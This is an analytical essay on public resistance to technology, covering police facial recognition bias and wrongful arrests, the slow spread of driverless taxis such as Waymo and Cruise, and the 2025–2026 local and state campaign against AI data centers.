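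The best software has improved since 2019, but NIST says that even the leading algorithms, which it describes as very accurate, generally still make more errors for some demographic groups than for others. With one algorithm, East Asian women set off false matches about 200 times as often as Eastern European women, partly because the test gallery contained more East Asian women. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. The size of the disparity therefore depends heavily on which product a police force buys.

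British police had bought flawed facial recognition software. In the test that the Home Office summarized, it found the right person in over 99% of searches if that person was in the image gallery. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* reports false positive rates of 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people, 5.5% for black people overall and 9.9% for black women.

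Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* describes documents showing that officials had known of the bias for over a year. Police forces had successfully lobbied against a fairer setting because it produced fewer potential suspects. The Home Office has bought a replacement that it says can run without significant differences between groups.

Bias in the software may still explain less of the American record than campaigners suggest. Grother and colleagues note that when a search always returns a fixed number of faces, such as 50, differences in false positive rates don't change how many innocent people appear on the list. The result then depends on how well the examiner judges the faces and on who is in the gallery. Argueta and colleagues cite an experiment which found that better software can make the examiner's job harder, because the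 wrong candidates look more like the right one.

### The known wrongful arrests

Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) name 14 people, most of them Black, whom American police had wrongfully arrested after a false match as of April 2026. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* describes another case, from June 2026, in which a North Carolina man spent three months in a Florida jail and lost his job, his home and custody of his children. The sheriff's office replied, in a statement quoted by Common Dreams, that the victim had picked the man out of a lineup, which is a weak defense if a face search supplied his picture.

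Fifteen arrests in about seven years is a small number compared with the many thousands of searches, but it is a minimum. MacMillan found that investigators rarely mention face searches in their reports, and that prosecutors in most places do not have to tell defendants about them. The arrests were largely avoidable. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although nobody had described the culprit as pregnant.

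### Surveillance

The case against surveillance gets stronger as the software improves, because a system that identifies people more accurately can better track them around a city and could record who attended a protest or visited a clinic. The Minneapolis campaigners feared that police were using facial recognition to identify protesters, according to VICE's *Facial Recognition Is Racist. Why Aren't More Cities Banning It?*, and Miami police did use it to arrest some. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), a British study, adds that even unbiased software can burden minorities more if police deploy it mostly in areas where minorities live.

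London's figures show how the objection to errors differs from the objection to surveillance. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces with live cameras, and the system raised only ten false alerts. Eight of the ten concerned black people, but the record might still reassure someone worried mainly about errors. A critic of surveillance would object that nearly all the faces scanned belonged to people the police had no reason to suspect.

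### What police gain

The same London deployments led to 962 arrests. Police also use face searches to identify missing people and the dead, and American investigators used them to find people who had stormed the Capitol in January 2021. These are real benefits, but the arrest count does not show how many of the suspects police would have caught anyway, or whether crime fell.

The best evidence on crime is a 2024 study in the journal *Cities* by the criminologist Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues, who compared 268 American cities between 1997 and 2020. They found that violent crime and homicide fell more where police had adopted facial recognition, without wider racial gaps in arrests for violence. The main doubt is that police departments choose when to adopt it, and a department that buys face search software may be hiring detectives or installing cameras at the same time, which makes the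 effects hard to separate. Still, the study is a reason to think that the bans did harm, including to some victims of violent crime.

### What the bans changed

Public resistance delayed police facial recognition locally. San Francisco's police have gone seven years without their own system, while the bans in Virginia and New Orleans lasted between one and two years. Nationally the delay was probably slight, because most police departments were never under a ban and the companies that withdrew were easy to replace.

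Rules on how police use a match may do more to prevent wrongful arrests, and these rules came partly from lawsuits. Under its settlement with Robert Williams, Detroit no longer lets officers seek an arrest warrant based only on a face search and a lineup. Indiana now forbids a lineup unless police have other evidence against the suspect. Argueta and colleagues think a law like Indiana's might have prevented many of the known wrongful arrests. It would not have helped Kimberlee Williams, because the Maryland detectives never held a lineup, and it does not limit how many faces police may scan.

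## Driverless cars

People can refuse to ride in a driverless taxi, whereas police can search for their faces without their knowledge. Most Americans tell pollsters they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless taxi, or robotaxi. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, has nevertheless built a large robotaxi service. A few places have kept robotaxis out, and regulators have restricted them after dangerous incidents, but most of the delay in deploying driverless cars came from the time needed to develop the technology.

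### What people say about riding

The American Automobile Association (AAA) has surveyed Americans about self-driving cars since 2016. In early 2017, 78% were afraid to ride in one (Gajanan, 2017, *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds*). The share fell to 63% by the end of that year. It then rose to 73% in the spring of 2018, after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian (Insurance Journal, 2018, *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles*). It was 54% in 2021, 55% in 2022, 68% in 2023 and 66% in 2024, according to Teslarati, and 61% in 2025 (Kothari, 2025, *Americans Are Still Afraid Of Robotaxis*).

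This series is too rough to support precise claims. The share who were afraid fell by 15 points within 2017 for no obvious reason, a bigger change than the 10-point rise after the Uber death. The answer options also seem to have changed. In 2025, 61% were afraid, 13% trusted the cars and 26% were unsure, but reports of the early surveys mention no unsure group. Adding that option would lower the share who are afraid even if nobody had changed their mind. Pew Research Center reworded its questions between 2017 and 2021, and warns that its figures for those years are not directly comparable.

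AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), which draws on the same questions asked every year since 2019, reports that drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis over those years and more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways. Gallup also found that fewer Americans consider driverless cars the safest option on the road. The share fell from 18% in 2018 to 13% in October 2025, according to James, in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*, while the share who expected driverless cars to be common within five years rose from 19% to 31%.

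Pew surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that 71% would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, including 43% who would be "not at all" comfortable (Bishop 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Only 7% would be extremely or very comfortable. Gallup estimates that 10% have already ridden in one, twice Pew's 5%, perhaps because some people count a car with driver assistance as driverless.

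### Does riding in one help?

People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with riding in one. In Pew's survey, 40% of them would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of everyone else. *America meets the self-driving car*, by Batur and Pendyala, reports an early 2026 survey of 8,567 adults, in which 72% of riders and 21% of non-riders would be at least "somewhat" comfortable riding alone.

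But riders choose to ride, and they are younger, richer and better educated than other people. All three groups are more comfortable with driverless cars to begin with.

Pew's figures could simply reflect that people who are already comfortable with driverless cars are more likely to ride in them. Of the 5% of adults who have ridden, 40% are very comfortable, which is 2% of all adults. Very comfortable people who have never ridden make up a little under 5%. About 30% of very comfortable people have therefore taken a ride, compared with about 3% of everyone else. If riding changed nobody's mind, very comfortable people must have been roughly nine times as likely to ride. A difference that large is plausible, since Batur and Pendyala found that adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those aged 65 or over. Riding probably does reassure some people, but these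 surveys cannot show how many.

Comparing places avoids part of this problem, because few people choose where to live based on robotaxis. InsideEVs describes a survey in which about 30% of parents in Waymo's service areas said they would let their children ride in a robotaxi, compared with 12% in cities without Waymo. However, Waymo may favor cities where people already like new technology.

Most people can remain unconvinced that driverless cars are safe after years of local service. Waymo has carried passengers in parts of Los Angeles since 2023. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5% of 1,280 county residents had used a driverless taxi in the past year, while 28% had used a service like Uber or Lyft. 9% considered driverless cars safe from crashes, the lowest rating for any kind of transport in the survey.

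The same people rated robotaxis better on safety from harassment and crime. Among women, 21% considered a driverless ride safe in this respect, compared with 13% for a ride with a driver. Women in a taxi may be worried about the driver, whereas some women who rode automatic elevators in 1963 missed the operator, who could have witnessed a crime.

### The Uber death in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators later found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. The backup driver had been watching a television show on her phone.

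Uber immediately stopped its tests in every city. Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test about a week later. Uber returned to public roads in Pittsburgh that December, after nine months, but never resumed testing in Arizona. It sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

The crash frightened people, much as seeing a model make a mistake put people off using it in the algorithm experiments. According to Insurance Journal, the share of millennial drivers who were too afraid to ride in a driverless car rose from 49% to 64%, more than in any other generation. A Tesla driver died in a California crash the same month, so the Uber death may not explain all of the increase. But Uber had stopped testing before anyone could measure this fear, and the fear did not stop its competitors. Waymo kept testing in the suburbs next to Tempe and opened a fully driverless service to the public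 there in 2020.

### The end of Cruise

Resistance was much more organized in San Francisco than in Tempe. By 2023, Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, were running driverless taxis in the city. Firefighters complained that the cars got in the way of emergency vehicles, and activists disabled the cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods. City officials objected too, but they had no veto, because California regulates driverless cars at the state level. In August 2023, state regulators allowed both companies to charge for rides across the city at all hours.

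That October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. It considered the cars unsafe and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise then voluntarily halted its driverless cars in the rest of the country.

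A regulator's finding stopped Cruise's driverless taxis in California, and the company itself stopped them elsewhere. Cruise never brought them back. It had resumed driving only with humans on board when General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition.

A terrible collision and Cruise's conduct afterwards explain the loss of its permits better than the activists' campaign does. The activists had spent months warning that the cars were unsafe, but Waymo faced the same opponents on the same streets, kept its permits and went on expanding. National opinion barely moved after the collision. The share of respondents who told AAA they were afraid of self-driving cars had already risen from 55% to 68% in a January 2023 survey, months before the collision, and it fell slightly in the next survey.

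### California's freeway ban

On November 11, 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Three of the cars had driven into a closed construction zone on Route 101 south of San Francisco on November 5, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280 the next day. According to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the department called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering active construction zones.

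Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips everywhere else it offered them, although California's order has no force outside the state. The five areas affected were the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Trips on ordinary streets continued in all five.

Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes an earlier pause in Waymo's freeway trips, in May 2026, and a federal recall report that listed more than a dozen intrusions into closed work zones. Waymo changed its software and resumed freeway trips later that year, but the changes evidently did not work well enough. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that its cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, and the DMV has given no date for lifting it.

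Public anger played at most a small part in the ban. Video of the car and the highway patrol spread widely before the ban became public, and Waymo told reporters that it took public feedback seriously, but the department's stated reason was a pattern of intrusions going back to May. Nobody was hurt in the November incidents, but a car that drives into a freeway work zone could easily kill someone.

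### New York says no

New York is the clearest case of people outside the industry blocking driverless taxis. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul included a robotaxi plan in her proposed state budget. According to Streetsblog Empire State's *Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs* (2026), the plan would have let towns and cities outside New York City opt into pilot programs. The state's motor vehicle department would have set the rules, and each company chosen would have paid a $1 million fee.

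Drivers' organizations led the opposition. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents more than 20,000 taxi and rideshare drivers, argued that robotaxis would destroy jobs. According to TTNews' *New York Pulls Robotaxi Plan in Blow to Waymo Expansion*, its director, Bhairavi Desai, expected upstate drivers who lost their jobs to look for work in the city. The Independent Drivers Guild also opposed the plan, and labor unions and street safety advocates were skeptical. Two legislators sponsored a bill to ban robotaxis. Supporters included disability advocates, some upstate businesses and the chair of the state senate's transportation committee.

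Hochul withdrew the plan on February 19, before the legislature had published its response to her budget. Her spokesperson said that after talks with "stakeholders, including in the legislature, it was clear that the support was not there" (Kachwala, 2026, *New York Governor Hochul Pulls Robotaxi Expansion Proposal*). One political strategist told Streetsblog Empire State that he was surprised the opposition was strong enough to make her give in.

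Robotaxis needed the legislature's permission, and a fairly small number of organized people were enough to persuade the governor that the legislature would not grant it.

The withdrawal of the robotaxi plan was not purely a victory for the public, because some of the resistance had commercial backing. Uber, which competes with Waymo for passengers, supports the Independent Drivers Guild. It had also spent more than $3 million on advertisements for Hochul's car insurance plan, and its chief executive had donated to her campaign. None of this shows that Uber asked her to drop the robotaxi plan, and the drivers had enough reason of their own to fight it.

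In a University of California San Diego study of 4,631 Americans surveyed in 2021, most respondents worried that driverless cars would cause job losses (HealthDay, 2026). Waymo's safety record could not have settled this concern, because a taxi driver can accept that the cars crash less often and still want them kept out to protect their job.

New York City's own pilot, which let Waymo test eight cars with trained specialists on board, lapsed soon afterwards, on March 31. Zipper (2026) writes in *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype* that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has shown no eagerness to revive it.

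### Boston, Austin and London

Boston has had a similar fight. After Waymo sent cars with human drivers to map the city in 2025, the Teamsters union campaigned against the company. City councilors proposed an ordinance requiring a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle and a study of the effects on jobs. Robotaxis make commercial sense mainly because they don't need a paid operator, so the operator requirement would have worked much like a ban.

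Texas, by contrast, passed a law in 2017 that allowed driverless cars on public roads and barred cities from regulating them, so Austin residents who disliked robotaxis could not block them through their city government.

Governments may allow robotaxis even when the public is wary of them. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars, buses, trains and metros?* found Britons the most wary of the eight nationalities polled, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. The British government nevertheless brought forward its schedule for the first robotaxi pilots, and Waymo planned to enter London in 2026.

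### Growth in spite of fear

Waymo's business grew fast even while most Americans stayed afraid of driverless cars. It gave 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments*. By 2026, InsideEVs put the figure at nearly 500,000 paid rides a week, still well short of the 1 million Waymo hoped to reach by the end of the year.

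Waymo's territory has grown as well. It launched in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, with a small service, Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, puts the number of cities at 15 in November 2026, while Aguilar Prieto counts 13 operating areas.

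These facts are compatible because a small service needs few customers. Seven percent of American adults is nearly 20 million people, far more than Waymo could carry. Marist Poll's *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025* (2025) found in a July 2025 survey that 56% of adults were unlikely to try a robotaxi, which leaves a large minority who might. Fear could limit the business once Waymo runs out of willing riders, but it is far from that point. Waymo drives a little over 4 million miles a week, less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive.

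### How safe the cars are

Waymo publishes a comparison of its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers. By June 2026, it covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers on the same kinds of roads. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer crashes over the whole distance. There were 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, a difference of 55 crashes.

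The Waymo figure comes from crash reports that federal law requires, and includes every crash in which anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault. The human figure comes from police records in the same counties. Waymo adjusts the human figure to give more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since dense city streets have more crashes, and raises the rate for injury crashes because an estimated 32% of them are not reported to police.

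Both adjustments make human drivers look worse. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. The weighting by area matters most in San Francisco, where Waymo estimates that humans would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.49 in Los Angeles. San Francisco accounts for only 30% of Waymo's miles but about 59% of the crashes the company claims to have avoided. If human drivers in San Francisco crashed no more often than those in Los Angeles, the overall reduction would still be about 73%.

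IIHS independently checked Waymo's record over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read each crash report and kept only crashes that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. They found 68% fewer crashes than among human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. But Waymo's overall crash rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. The comparison is based on only 64 Waymo crashes.

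Another complaint is that the average human driver is too easy a comparison, because the average includes people who are drunk, asleep or driving old cars. Waymo replies that nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so their crash rate is hard to calculate. The effect of newer cars is easier to test. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims across 25 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had about 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent models.

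Deaths are too rare to show yet whether Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers. US roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would cause about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered. Even no deaths over that distance would be weak evidence that Waymo is safer, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 1-in-20 chance of the same result. For this reason, Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths.

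A fleet can also fail in ways that a single driver cannot, because every Waymo car runs much the same software and a flaw in one is probably in all of them. Three cars drove into the same construction zone on November 5, and their mistakes were related. A bad software update could in principle cause many crashes in a day, and an average over past miles is a poor measure of that risk.

Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, because the company has driven too few miles on them, so the 82% figure is not evidence against California's freeway ban. The figure doesn't apply to other companies either. The IIHS study, *Rise of the machines*, limits its conclusions to the cars it examined, and Waymo is the only operator that publishes its driverless mileage.

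GHSA, the association of state highway safety officials, complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human drivers* that Americans expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths human drivers cause. That seems right about ordinary city driving, where the evidence for Waymo's safety is now strong. But some extra caution is reasonable, because nobody has yet had the chance to count driverless cars' worst failures.

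### How much of the delay is resistance

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how long public resistance has delayed driverless cars in the United States, but the dates are enough for a rough one.

Eleven years passed between the start of Google's project and Waymo's public launch in Phoenix. Resistance can explain very little of that time, since Arizona's government had welcomed the companies and most of the work was getting the cars to drive safely. Texas is an even better test, because after its 2017 law the companies needed no city's permission. Nobody offered driverless rides to the public in Austin until Cruise did at the end of 2022, and that delay of five and a half years must be almost entirely due to the technology and the cost of deploying it.

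Since 2020, Waymo has usually had more places willing to accept it than it could serve. A refusal in one city therefore hurts the company less than it seems to, because it can send the same cars and engineers somewhere else, though residents of the city that refused still have to wait.

In New York State, the withdrawal probably set Waymo back at least a year, since it has to win over the same legislature in a later session. Part of that year might have passed without robotaxis anyway, because Waymo notes that the cities in its safety data get no appreciable snow, and Rochester gets around eight feet in a typical winter. In New York City, the delay could be much longer, because even the governor's plan left the city out.

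The freeway ban is mostly due to unfinished technology. It is a legal restriction, but California would have had no reason to impose it on cars that could recognize a closed lane. Unfinished technology also explains much of Cruise's suspension, although Cruise might have got back on the road sooner if it had been honest with the regulator.

A reasonable guess is that, by the end of 2026, public resistance had delayed robotaxis in the country as a whole by a few months, while the technology had delayed them by more than a decade. The delay from resistance is small nationally because resistance succeeded in few places. It could grow quickly if New York keeps robotaxis out while they become common elsewhere.

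### What a year of delay costs

Suppose that a large city keeps robotaxis out for a year, and that they would otherwise have driven 1 million miles a week there, or 52 million miles in the year. That is about a quarter of what Waymo drives nationally, so a new service would take some time to reach it. The number of injury crashes avoided is then

(human miles replaced × human crash rate) − (robotaxi miles × robotaxi crash rate)

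If every robotaxi mile replaces a mile that a person would have driven, and Waymo's average rates hold in the new city, robotaxis would prevent about 161 injury crashes (52 × 3.77 − 52 × 0.67), including about ten that involve a serious injury or a death. This estimate changes a lot with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Effect of robotaxis on injury crashes in a year |
|---|---|
| Waymo's average rates, and every mile replaces human driving | 161 fewer |
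| Los Angeles rates (2.49 for humans, 0.86 for Waymo) | 85 fewer |
| Average rates, but only half the miles replace human driving | 63 fewer |
| Robotaxis that crash 20% more often than people | 39 more |

The third row allows for cars that drive empty between passengers, and for trips that people would otherwise have made by train or not at all. In each of the first three rows, keeping the cars out for a year means more people get hurt, and few of them will know that a robotaxi might have prevented their injury. The total is modest for one city but would be far larger if robotaxis did a substantial share of all driving.

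The last row is for an operator worse than Waymo, and a city would be right to refuse such a company. But a city may find it hard to tell which kind of company is applying, because federal rules require operators to report crashes but not miles driven. Unless a company volunteers its mileage, as Waymo does, outsiders can't calculate its crash rate.

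## The campaign against AI data centers, 2025–2026

AI companies need more and more data centers, which are buildings full of computers, to train and run their models. A robotaxi company shut out of one city can send its cars to another, but a data center can't be moved. In 2025 and 2026, Americans in almost every state organized against new data centers. Local governments adopted hundreds of moratoria, and voters sided against data centers almost everywhere the issue was on the ballot. Construction still reached record levels, mainly because the restrictions didn't cover most of the projects already under way.

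### Why data centers are exposed

The largest data centers, called hyperscale, draw at least 100 megawatts of electricity, about as much as 80,000 American homes, and often cover hundreds of acres. To build one, a developer needs land, a grid connection, zoning approval, environmental permits, and usually cooling water. Any of these can fall through, and local officials control several of them.

Many towns were unprepared for data centers because their zoning codes had no category for them, according to *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a survey of local pauses on data centers and energy projects. A hyperscale data center is not quite a warehouse, an office or a light factory. It can use 50 times as much electricity per square foot as a typical commercial building, and its cooling equipment and generators make a constant noise of 75 to 85 decibels outdoors, yet it may employ only 50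 to 150 people once it is running. Officials cited the gap in zoning codes more often than any other reason for a moratorium.

Some proposals are also very large for the places that must approve them. "Project West" in Troup County, Georgia, would cost $9.7 billion, cover 513 acres and draw nearly 600 megawatts. Nearly 900 people came to one hearing in Monroe County, also in Georgia. Opponents include urban progressives worried about the climate and rural conservatives who don't want to lose farmland.

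A town that refuses a data center gives up tax revenue and some jobs, but its residents can still use AI that runs elsewhere. European shoppers were in a similar position with GM food.

### How opposition grew

Data Center Watch's early 2025 report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, counted 142 activist groups in 24 states. Data Center Watch's count reached 396 by the end of that year and 833 three months later, according to Fortune (2026). Because groups can vary greatly in size, these counts are better evidence of how far opposition had spread than of how many people had joined it.

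Polls find broad opposition too, but the size of the majority depends on the question. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* gives a national figure. In Ohio, 71% favored a temporary ban on new construction in an October 2026 poll by Bowling Green State University. Ohioans aren't necessarily more hostile than other Americans, because the two polls asked different questions. Someone might favor a pause while officials write rules but accept a data center afterwards, or object to one nearby but not to one in the next county. Including the word "AI" in a question probably also affects the answers, because it prompts people to think about chatbots and jobs as well as a building. Changing any of these details between two surveys could create an apparent fall in support or hide a real one.

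A Milltown poll found that only 8% of opponents know of a data center near their home, so most opposition can't come from living near one. It may come from news coverage, from higher electricity bills that people blame on data centers, or from a dislike of AI, for which data centers are a convenient target. But the 8% doesn't show that opponents are wrong about the effects. People usually oppose a building before it goes up, and some may live near a data center without knowing it.

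### Local moratoria

Bommarito's survey is the most thorough record of the local moratoria. He searched about 4,400 documents, such as ordinances and resolutions, and removed duplicates that only extended an existing moratorium. This left 222 moratoria in 30 states as of April 2026, about 207 of which covered data centers. Ohio had the most with 35, followed by Michigan with 34 and Georgia with 24. Of the moratoria with a recorded date, 59 came in 2025 and 130 in the first four months of 2026.

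The total overstates how many moratoria were in force, because it includes proposed and pending ones. Still, new moratoria rose from 8 in June 2025 to 173 in June 2026, according to a later version of the same data used in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026). By August 2026, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026).

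Most of these pauses are short. The median was one year among the moratoria whose length Bommarito could measure. Mason, Michigan, lifted a 90-day moratorium after less than five weeks, once it had created a zoning district for technology companies. Memphis also chose a shorter pause, according to Building Design+Construction's *Memphis opts for short-term data center pause instead of one-year moratorium* (2026). A short pause can still end a project if the developer loses patience. In Howell Township, Michigan, a developer withdrew its request to rezone land for a $1 billion campus backed by Meta after the township adopted a six-month moratorium.

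Many moratoria are also badly written. Of 348 texts that Bommarito analyzed, 59% did not define what they were pausing and 77% contained no exemptions. A vague moratorium is easier to challenge in court, and data center developers can afford to sue.

American towns and counties have only the powers their states give them. Pennsylvania and Virginia do not allow local moratoria, and West Virginia passed a law in 2025 that bars towns from pausing data centers. Virginia's rule matters most, because Loudoun County has more data centers than anywhere else in the world. The county had concluded that it could not lawfully impose a blanket moratorium, and instead required each new project to get special approval. In September 2026 its board voted to pause new applications anyway, according to a headline carried with DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Virginia's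 Supreme Court struck down a similar freeze on development applications in 1975, so a developer would have a good case against this one.

### Statewide pauses

State governments acted later than towns, but their pauses cover much more capacity. Maine's legislature was the first to approve a statewide moratorium, in 2026, but the governor vetoed it.

New York then became the first state to impose a moratorium. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that halts new data centers needing more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects on the grid, water and air. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) reports that more than 12 gigawatts of large projects, including data centers, were seeking grid connections in the state at the time. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

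Texas matters more to the industry because it is the largest American market. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott told regulators to stop approving grid connections for new data centers until they had audited the projects' power and water use (Kite and Rowe, 2026, *Texas halts power grid connections for new data centers*). On September 21, he also suspended the environmental permits that data centers need to generate their own power on site. The grid operator aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). But regulators had already resumed reviewing permits by November 18, so the permit freeze lasted about eight weeks (Scripps News, 2026, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*).

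It is hard to say how much public resistance contributed to the Texas pause. The stated reasons were the grid and the water supply, and a grid operator facing a huge number of requests might want an audit even if nobody had protested. But Abbott was running for re-election against an opponent who had called for a moratorium. He froze permits six weeks before the vote, and regulators started work again two weeks after he lost. The timing makes a political motive plausible but doesn't prove one.

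Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, barred data centers from state land and then asked regulators to pause environmental permits for them. DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* calls the pause a de facto moratorium. It began on October 9, 2026, and runs until July 2027.

### The vote of November 3

Voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers on November 3, 2026. They chose restriction in 40 of them, according to Trapnell (2026), *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Sunbury and three other Ohio cities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville, Urbana and others banned all data centers. In several places the ban won more than 70% of the vote.

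Some of these votes change a city's charter, but others, including some in Illinois, only advise officials. Counts of these votes vary. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, counts thirteen states. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) includes referendums on bans, on rezoning particular sites and on agreements with developers. In some of these contests, people restricted data centers by voting no.

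Opponents won 40 of 41 measures, which shows that where they won, they represented a majority of voters and not just the people who turn up at hearings. The results can't be generalized to all American towns, because measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized, often because a developer wants to build nearby.

In the races for governor, Democrats who took hard lines on data centers won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, where Republicans had long held the office, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). There is little evidence that the issue decided these races. Ruddock, who sympathizes with the opponents, points out that one issue rarely decides a statewide race, and that voters were also worried about the cost of living and corruption. In Ohio both nominees supported a pause, so the issue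 gave voters little reason to prefer one over the other.

The elections for Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, are better evidence that voters cared. Democrats won two of its five seats in 2025 after campaigns about data centers and electricity bills. They won a third in 2026, which gave them control for the first time since 1996. Unlike most local ballot measures, these elections changed who decides how much households pay for the grid.

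The industry's political spending did not obviously help it. A network of political groups linked to Leading the Future, a committee funded by AI investors and executives, spent millions of dollars on races around the country, and one of its affiliates spent heavily in Ohio. Ruddock says the groups gained little from the spending.

### Counting blocked projects

The most widely quoted figures on the campaign's success come from Data Center Watch, which belongs to the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026). Data Center Watch tracks the political risks of data center projects and sells some of its research, including the full report on the second quarter of 2026, so it has a commercial interest in making those risks look large. Its counts are still useful because they draw attention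 to real disputes, but they need careful reading.

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that the first quarter had the largest concentration of disrupted projects on record. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports lower figures for the second quarter.

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Announced value | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 48 | $156 billion | $3.3 billion |
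| January–March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | $1.7 billion |
| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | $1.5 billion |

"Blocked or delayed" covers two different outcomes. A blocked project has lost its site because officials refused it or the developer gave up, while a delayed project may still open, perhaps only a few months late. Data Center Watch's first report counted $64 billion in projects over two years, of which $18 billion was blocked and $46 billion was delayed. If the proportions were the same in the first quarter of 2026, only about $37 billion of the $130 billion was blocked.

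The rows of the table add up to 168 projects worth $354 billion, but this total is correct only if no project appears twice. A campus delayed from February to June could count in both the first and second quarters of 2026. A developer that loses one site may also propose much the same campus in the next county. The first proposal then stays in the tally as blocked, although the computing capacity is only late. If the second county also refuses, the tally counts the same campus as two blocked projects.

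The dollar totals also depend heavily on a few giant proposals. Project Jupiter, a planned campus in New Mexico, would cost $165 billion, more than the total for all of 2025. Davis and Olson report that Oracle has taken steps to protect itself from the cost of delays there, which stem from local opposition and from problems with permits and the power supply. Counting the whole $165 billion as the work of opponents would therefore be misleading.

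The value of disrupted projects fell by almost half between the first and second quarters of 2026, while the number of new moratoria was rising towards its June peak. This may be because many towns passed moratoria before anyone had proposed a data center there. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes local and state governments doing this. An early moratorium may keep developers away, but counts of blocked projects don't include data centers that were never proposed.

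### What developers are still building

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips and data centers, checked the moratoria against individual projects and found about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity in areas with moratoria, not counting the Texas permit freeze. Only three projects, totaling about 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to open late, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. SemiAnalysis expected 38 gigawatts to open in the United States in 2027.

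Most of the moratoria did not delay data center projects. Some did not cover the project's site. A county's pause, for example, does not apply inside a city with its own zoning powers. Others came after the developer already had its permit, which often allows it to keep building, or will expire before the developer needs the paused approval.

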